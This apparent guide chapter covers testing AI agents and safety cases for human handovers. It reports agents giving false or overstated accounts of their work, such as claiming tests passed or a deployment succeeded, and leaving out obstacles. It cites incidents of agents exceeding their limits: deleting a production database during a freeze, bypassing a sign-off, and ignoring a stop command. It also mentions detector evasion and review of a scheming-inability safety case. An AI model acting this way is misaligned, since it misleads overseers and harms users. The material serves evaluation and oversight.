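Yang and colleagues took one report from each session they sampled in SWE-chat, the public collection of developers' sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They compared the report's claims with the session's record up to that moment. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the record contradicts or doesn't support, and 100 contained two or more.

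This figure is not directly comparable with OverclaimBench's 80.4 percent, which covers only incomplete reviews. Across all OverclaimBench runs, 54.6 percent of the reports were misleading, and the tasks were chosen to be hard. Yang and colleagues also count more kinds of error, such as wrong technical explanations. The developers in their study had agreed to publish their logs and worked on public code, so results may differ for company projects.

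To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they separately analysed 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one kind.

| Kind of claim | Share | A case | What a reviewer should inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin started in a test with an imitation client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung. | Which conditions the test covered |
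| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent kept one line of a code checker's output, which showed only that the check had run, and reported "All clean". | The full output |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it. | Tests that separate the possible causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to the previous version. | The version that the evidence concerns |

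This table excludes errors that no user noticed, which may be of different kinds from those listed. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

### A detector for unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues turned these categories into FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the record. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and scored it by macro-F1. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are right) and recall *R* (the share of bad claims it catches):

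F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. The same model scored 80.42 percent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, while the simple request caught only 60 percent. This difference matters most to a user, but the average hides it. About 91 percent of FaithDetector's alarms were correct, but that share depends on how common unfaithful claims are. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 5 percent were, about a third of the same detector's alarms would be false.

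Developers might also use such a detector to train agents, but Yang and colleagues warn that this could teach agents to evade it. Developers who train agents with one detector should therefore test them with another, and with people.

### What a short report may leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven, in the 5,115 sessions where they could measure it. This is less worrying than it sounds, because their method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't cover more than 7 percent of them, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report's coverage was only about 1.6 percentage points lower than in other sessions, so brevity is hardly a warning sign.

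An omission matters if it would change what the user does next. By that standard, a report must include:

- any part of the request that the agent did not complete;
- checks that failed or did not run;
- obstacles, and how the agent got around them;
- changes outside the request, or ones that are hard to undo;
- assumptions the agent made instead of asking.

A tester can check whether an omission matters by giving one group of users the report as written and another group the same report with the missing fact added. Both groups then decide whether to accept the work, inspect it or send it back. If their decisions differ, the report should have included the fact.

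Sessions in which the agent changed course are worth checking first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). They compared only six broad types of action, so this doesn't prove that any particular sentence in a report was false.

### Unmentioned obstacles in GPT-6.2

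Developers test for some of these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

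The honesty of a report therefore depends on the product's instructions as well as the model. A company that puts the same model into its own tool can't assume it will benefit from OpenAI's instructions, so it should repeat the test with the exact instructions it will ship.

Tests with obstacles also don't replace tests like OverclaimBench, in which the agent could have finished the work. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because graders often can't tell whether the work took place. They note that OpenAI had already trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still claimed a full review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. An agent that has learned to admit when it can't do a task may still not admit when it has skipped work it could have done.

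### One report, claim by claim

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to change the payment forms in a web shop and its mobile app so that they reject expired cards, to run the tests, and to put the new version on a test site.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the web shop's payment form | Contents displayed |
| 2 | Edit the form to reject expired cards | Saved |
| 3 | Search the mobile app for its payment form | Three files found, none opened |
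| 4 | Run all 212 tests | 206 passed; 6 payment tests skipped because a file of test cards is missing |
| 5 | Upload the change to the test site as version 42 | Accepted |
| 6 | Request the test site's status | Healthy, running version 41 |

The agent reports: "The payment forms in the web shop and the mobile app now reject expired cards. All tests pass, and the new version is running on the test site. The old form accepted expired cards because of a time-zone error."

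The reviewer splits the report into claims and looks for the step that would establish each one.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The web form rejects expired cards | Step 2 changed the form, but no test exercised the change | Unsupported |
| The mobile form rejects them too | The agent never opened the files it found in step 3 | False |
| All tests pass | Six did not run, and they were the relevant ones | False |
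| The new version is running on the test site | Step 6 returned version 41 | False |
| A time-zone error caused the fault | No step examined the cause | Unsupported |

A checker that only looked for a matching action would accept three of these claims, because the agent did edit the web form, run the tests and upload the new version. The reviewer also has to check what each action established. If the test site had switched to version 42 a minute later, the result would have been right, but the agent would still have had no basis for its claim.

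The reviewer then looks for anything in the request and the log that the report leaves out, and finds that the agent didn't mention the missing file of test cards. An accurate report, 11 words longer than the false one, could read: "I changed the web shop's payment form to reject expired cards, but the six payment tests could not run because the file of test cards is missing. I have not changed the mobile app. I uploaded version 42, but the test site was still running version 41 when I checked."

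### When the agent should have asked

An agent's report arrives after the work, when the damage may already be done, but its questions and requests for approval reach the user in time to change the outcome. Two taxonomies from 2026 describe how these exchanges fail. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 failure modes. Some arise while the agent works, some after an error, and some over months of use. All 12 appeared both when a user took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone, so an approval step doesn't by itself remove any of them. The table pairs some of the incidents with tests that could have exposed the weakness.

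| What went wrong | Incident | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step before the action that mattered | A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records | List every action that is hard to undo and try to trigger each one |
| The agent inherited a person's authority | Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's access to bypass a two-person sign-off, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours | Run the agent from an account with full rights and see whether it still needs the second person |
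| The agent ignored a prohibition | Replit's agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes | Forbid an action, then make it the easiest way to finish the task |
| The stop command failed | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails, more than 200 in all, until its user reached her computer | Send "stop" from a phone in mid-task and count the actions that follow |

Wang and colleagues add that people can come to approve requests without reading them. Incident reports rarely reveal this, so it needs an experiment.

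Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure from users' Reddit posts about agents, then showed scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. The posts contained 276 complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking and 81 about agents that asked needlessly. The experienced users rated needless requests as mild, at 1.93 on a five-point severity scale. The failures they rated most severe tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice, and they rated acting without permission as both severe and hard to notice.

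Before seeing any scenarios, the study's participants described a failure from memory, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. How often they named a kind was unrelated to how many people had experienced it. A tester who asks "Did anything go wrong?" will therefore get a poor list, and should describe specific failures instead.

### Whether a request lets the user decide well

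Asking has a cost, which a simple rule makes visible. Suppose an action is wrong with probability *p*, a user who is asked catches a wrong action with probability *d*, a mistake costs *L* minutes to repair, and answering takes *c* minutes. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If the agent has a 5 percent chance of error, the user catches 60 percent of errors and a repair takes two hours, a request saves 3.6 minutes on average, well above the one minute it takes to answer. If the user has got into the habit of clicking "approve" because requests are frequent, and *d* has dropped to 10 percent, a request saves only 0.6 minutes, less than the time it takes to answer. Needless requests may therefore do more harm than their mild rating suggests. For an action that nobody can undo, *L* is so large that the agent should almost always ask, and the designer's task is to keep *d* high.

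Testers can measure *d* by planting harmful requests, as with remote operators. They should also vary what the request says. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A test based on this case could show one group of participants "Clean up the desktop?" and another group the list of folders the agent would delete. Before participants answer, the tester would ask both groups what will happen if they approve and whether they could undo it.

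More detail doesn't always help. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 newcomers use two earlier agents, Operator and Manus, and found that the amount of communication overwhelmed the newcomers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface meant to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

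Clarifying questions need a slightly different test. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks them when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the model can continue with other work in the meantime and proceed on sensible assumptions if nobody replies, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions. A tester can check this with pairs of tasks, each missing one fact. In one task the missing fact affects the result, such as which of two customers should get a refund. In the other it doesn't, such as the name of a temporary file. A good agent asks only in the first. The tester then leaves the question unanswered and checks whether the agent holds off on the refund and whether its final report lists any assumptions it made.

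## Assemble the evidence and keep it valid after release

By the time a car goes on sale, its maker may have a proof about the mode icon, thousands of simulated drives, and video of a few hundred people putting down a book to take control. None of these alone shows that a handover is safe, so a safety case has to connect them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide a safety case into three parts. Claims are what must hold, evidence is what testers observed, and an argument explains why the test evidence supports a claim about the system in use. They consider the argument the weak part for AI agents. It is often weak for takeover requests too, because a volunteer in a simulator may respond differently from a tired owner on a motorway at night.

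### A small safety case for a takeover request

The top claim should be narrow enough that a reader can tell when it stops applying. For the Level 3 car with fading lane lines, it could be "With software version 3.1, on motorways at up to 130 km/h, either the fallback user takes control safely within ten seconds of the request or the car stops safely." The limits in the table are the illustrative ones from the earlier requirements, and the results are invented.

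| Link | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | The request starts at least 10 s before control must have passed | Simulated and track runs with markings removed | The test markings resemble worn markings on real roads |
| Message | The signal always starts, and lasts until the user has control or the stop begins | Model checking, plus recordings from the finished car | The car's program matches the model |
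| Noticing | At least 95% of users look up within 3 s | 59 of 59 people who had been reading for 20 minutes | Owners stay as alert as the participants, even after months of use |
| Understanding | At least 95% know by 6 s that they must drive | 59 of 59 other people, asked when the simulator froze | The simulator's signals match the car's |
| Action | At least 95% are watching the road and steering within the lane by 9 s | 59 of 59 other people, timed from an unannounced request | People drive the car as they drive the simulator |
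| No response | The car begins its own safe stop by 10 s and completes it | Track runs with a tester who ignores the request | Whatever hid the lane lines has not also impaired the stop |

The proof covers every order of events in the model but not people's reactions, which the user tests cover for only one signal in one situation. The argument can combine the two results only if the car sends the same signal that people responded to in the study. If the production car has a quieter chime, both results are still correct, but together they no longer support the top claim.

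The three rows about people also don't establish a 95 percent success rate for the whole handover. If a different 5 percent of users fail at each link, 15 percent fail somewhere. To support 95 percent overall without assuming how the failures overlap, each of the three tests would have to support a 98.33 percent success rate with 98.33 percent confidence. Each would need 244 users without a failure, since 0.9833²⁴⁴ is just below 0.0167. A single test of the whole sequence needs only 59. The action test comes close to testing the whole sequence, because someone who is steering after nine seconds has noticed the request. The case should therefore rest mainly on the action test and use the other two to find out why people fail, or whether they did the right thing without knowing why.

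Suppose 5 percent of users fail to take over and the safe stop fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. Five requests in 100,000 would end with neither a driver nor a safe stop. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. A dirty camera could both delay the request and impair the stop. A user who wakes after the stop has begun could grab the wheel and cancel it. The tester who ignored the request never touched the wheel, so the maker also needs runs in which someone grabs it during the stop.

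### How York's guidance treats the human role

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages of work for developers, each ending with a template for part of the safety case. Version 1.1, published in July 2026, mainly changed the verification stage, where developers must justify how their tests and proofs work together. The guidance advises them to use formal verification only in combination with testing.

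Developers consider the human role early, when they define what the system does by itself. If a person has to monitor the system and intervene, developers should set out who is responsible for what. They consider the human role again when they analyse how the system enters and leaves autonomous operation. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels, so it repeatedly hands control to its crew. The ship could keep control when the channel becomes too narrow, or give it up in a wide channel when the crew isn't ready.

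They also list five problems with handing control to a person:

- People may need a long time to take over. Hawkins and colleagues mention about 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise a car's steering, so a user who is within the lane at nine seconds could still be steering unsteadily long afterwards.
- People are bad at monitoring for long periods.
- They lose skills they rarely use, and handovers tend to happen when driving is difficult.
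- They may override a system that is behaving safely because they don't understand it.
- If it is unclear who has authority, mode confusion can follow.

The list of five problems is sound, but it appears in a note, so a developer could treat it as optional reading. The guidance marks requirements with the word "shall" and uses notes only for clarification. Its questions about test coverage concern safety requirements, operating conditions, scenarios and rare events, but not different kinds of users. A sample requirement that an insulin pump's alarms "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb ICU nurses" has no measure or threshold.

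The table of typical transitions has a more serious gap. It lists giving up control within the system's intended conditions as safe if the handover succeeds in time, but once the system has left those conditions, the entry is only "should be safe". The person probably has the least time to take over in that second case, so a developer who copies the table could overlook the handover that most needs a test. York could repeat the requirement for a timely handover there, turn the five problems into required checks and add user groups to the coverage questions.

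### What York found in 22 projects

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects that York's own programme had supported, in fields from healthcare to quarrying. They found that only one, ASSIST, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. ASSIST's researchers, who were adapting an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service, observed and interviewed people, then mapped how staff, tasks, tools, the organisation and the surroundings affected one another. They used this map to recommend how the service should use the AI.

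Other projects examined part of the picture:

| Project | What it did about people | What Preston and colleagues found missing or useful |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSCAD, cars | Predicted how distracted drivers would take over, and involved users in the evaluation | It called itself "human-centred" but did not study the wider system |
| MeSAPro, fruit-picking robots | Listed hazards and rated their severity | It was unclear whether the list covered the full system, so it may have missed some |
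| TIGARS, cars | Used two methods of system analysis to derive requirements for resilience | A study of the work system could have strengthened its assurance case |
| ALMI, home-care robots | Surveyed medical staff, carers and possible users about their needs | A good example of involving users |
| UWE, assistive robots | Surveyed the training needs of health professionals | The results could inform training and standards |
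| WIZARD, air traffic control | Used a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, in which a person usually plays the part of the unfinished machine | Designers can study the interaction before they build the system |

Consulting users and other stakeholders was among the most common steps. It helps designers learn what people want, but a panel or survey can't show whether someone will notice a warning.

The count of one in 22 may be slightly too low. The team on another project, about managing medication, described it as a study of the clinical system rather than the technology, and one project concerned shipping law. Preston and colleagues judged afterwards which projects would have benefited from a broader approach, and they did not show that any project had missed a particular hazard. Still, these were safety research projects with expert support, and commercial teams with a launch date seem unlikely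 to do better unprompted. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes the BIG argument, a template from York that covers both the technology and its social setting.

### How to review a safety case

A reviewer can start at the top claim and work down.

1. **Look for claims without evidence.** Trace every sub-claim to a test result or a proof. Do the same for assumptions, because a statement such as "users will know which mode is active" may appear there to avoid the need for a test.
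2. **Compare versions and populations.** Next to each result, write the software version, the exact signals, the participants and the conditions. A study of people aged 18 to 44 doesn't support a claim about drivers of 70.
3. **Search for people used as safeguards.** List every hazard that the case dismisses because "the operator will intervene". For each one, ask what the operator sees, how long they have, and how often operators succeeded in a test.
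4. **Check whether anyone tested the system and the person together.** Participants may have responded to a recorded alarm while engineers tested the real car with a professional driver. Ask for at least one test in which a real fault makes the real system alert an ordinary user.

External reviewers did something like the third check on a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers objected that the case did not specify what human oversight would consist of in practice. They also said that a model can produce more than people can realistically review, and that the people overseeing it suffer from alert fatigue and time pressure.

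### What voids the evidence after release

The York guidance covers only work done before release. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue that some of a safety case's assumptions will prove false in operation, and that wrong assumptions about human interaction often cause breakdowns. They propose a process that designers can repeat on a schedule and whenever a warning sign appears.

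In the small safety case, a software update that changes the chime voids the evidence for noticing and understanding, and probably for action. An update can also void evidence without changing any signal. Suppose better cameras reduce takeover requests from one a week to two a year. Users would then get almost no practice and might stop expecting a request.

Evidence can become invalid when the users change, even if the car stays the same. The noticing test assumed that owners would stay as alert as the participants, which may no longer be true after a year. New groups of users arrive when the maker sells to rental companies, enters a country with a different language or lowers the price. Second-hand buyers are easy to forget because the maker may never hear from them. The safety case should state who the users are, and someone should compare that description with the actual users at least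 once a year.

### Agents that change without an update

Richard and colleagues studied what happens to evidence when the system adapts. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They compared these assumptions with seven properties of AI agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate work.

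| Standard tests assume that | An agent can break the assumption because |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort its possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It works out new actions as it pursues a goal |
| Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to tools and other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after release |
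| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Small differences build up from step to step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can alter its behaviour under the same version number |
| Its objective stays the same | It changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents send each other free-form messages that no specification covers |
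| A person can understand it and intervene in time | It adapts, delegates and may act faster than anyone can check |

One of their scenarios is an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the agent's earlier inferences mixed with observations and can't tell them apart. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when estimated positions looked like satellite positions. In the agent scenario, no cable has come loose and no software has changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

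To detect such changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed its tests. Testers regularly give the copy a sample of the working agent's tasks and compare the two agents' results. They first need to run the frozen copy several times on each task, because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. They should compare messages as well as actions. For example, if the frozen copy usually tells the user about files it skipped and the working agent no longer does, the earlier evidence about honest reports is no longer valid.

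Richard and colleagues drew their conclusions from public documents and did not test them on agents in operation. They also did not assess the last assumption in the table, because doing so requires studies with people. They write that until such studies exist, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence and not on evidence that oversight takes place.

### What to monitor, and when to test again

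| Signal from the field | What it may mean | How it can mislead | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests | Users don't notice or understand them | Some users let the car stop on purpose | Ask a sample of users what happened, and repeat the noticing test |
| Late takeovers | The system asks later, or people respond more slowly | Traffic or weather may have changed | Time the system and the person separately |
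| Reversed decisions | An operator withdraws an approval, or a user undoes an agent's work, after learning more | People also change their minds for unrelated reasons | Ask what they believed when they decided |
| Complaints | A message confuses people | People with a false belief may not know they should complain | Compare complaints with the log, and interview people who did not complain |

Bystanders and emergency crews leave no record in the system, so its maker also has to collect their reports. These include calls like the ones San Francisco's dispatchers made to Waymo months before the power cut.

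A rise in a signal may be due to chance. Suppose a fleet issues 1,000 takeover requests a week and normally has eight late takeovers. If the maker investigates any week with 16 or more, and late takeovers occur independently, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 120 weeks. If the true rate doubles, the maker has a 53 percent probability of detecting the change in any one week and a 78 percent probability of detecting it within two.

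Later rates must be compared with the rate at release. Richard and colleagues warn that a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline. If the share of late takeovers grows by a tenth every month, each month looks only slightly worse than the last, but the share more than triples in a year.

Richard and colleagues point out that a rise in approvals can mean either that the system has become more reliable or that operators have stopped checking its recommendations. They advise recording each rejection and the reason for it. Planting wrong recommendations, as in the tests of remote operators, shows whether operators are still checking.

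Field data can show that something has changed, but usually not why, so the safety case should say in advance which test to repeat:

- After a change to a signal, its timing or the set of modes, repeat the model checking and the user tests.
- After a change to the sensors or their software, repeat the fault tests. Repeat the user tests as well if requests become later, rarer or more frequent.
- Before selling to a new group of users, test that group separately.
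- If nothing has changed, test experienced users after a year, with one unannounced request each.

Each piece of evidence should also have an expiry date and a named person who must renew it or withdraw the claim it supports. Otherwise the maker can keep using an old result because nobody has disproved it. For small changes, Richard and colleagues point to change control plans, which let the US medical-device regulator approve a limited range of modifications in advance. A carmaker's plan could allow new colours for the music menu but not for the takeover icon.

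### The objection that the conclusion comes first

A manufacturer writes a safety case to sell its product, so it has a reason to collect only supportive evidence. The York templates illustrate this danger because each starts with a conclusion, such as that the system "remains safe during all transitions", and the developer fills in the system's name and the evidence. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had the same weakness, although it didn't use a template. UN Regulation 185 relies on safety cases, so carmakers could make the same mistake and still get a regulator's approval.

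Defenders can reply that a written argument gives critics something precise to attack. A test report can list "59 of 59 passed" and omit that the participants were new to the car, whereas the table above puts the assumption next to the result. That reply works only if a critic reads the case and has the expertise and time to challenge it.

A stronger remedy is to assign someone to argue the opposite. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a "defeater", and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to characterise and manage them. The DeepMind reviewers went further by writing whole counter-cases. DeepMind had already identified several related weaknesses in its reliance on human oversight, but the outside reviewers still found more. Self-criticism is therefore useful but doesn't replace independent review. In another counter-case, the reviewers argued that tests of a product can't justify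 its release without evidence about the organisation behind it. For a fleet operator, that evidence would include whether anyone acts on late takeovers and complaints.

A fair argument may still depend on methods that don't exist yet. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project page from the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify, particularly for teams of people and machines. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect that combining several extensions to conventional safety assurance may only partly close the gaps for AI-based systems.

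The objection is a good reason not to let the maker write the safety case alone, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases. Whoever designs a fixed test also chooses the participants and conditions, and may never have to defend those choices. Regulators could reduce the bias by requiring makers to register each claim before testing, along with the result that would make them withdraw it. For the takeover request, that result would be a single failure among the 59 users. Regulators could also require the maker to pay for a counter-case but let the authority choose who writes it, since reviewers who depend on the maker for their next contract also have a reason to reach the expected conclusion.
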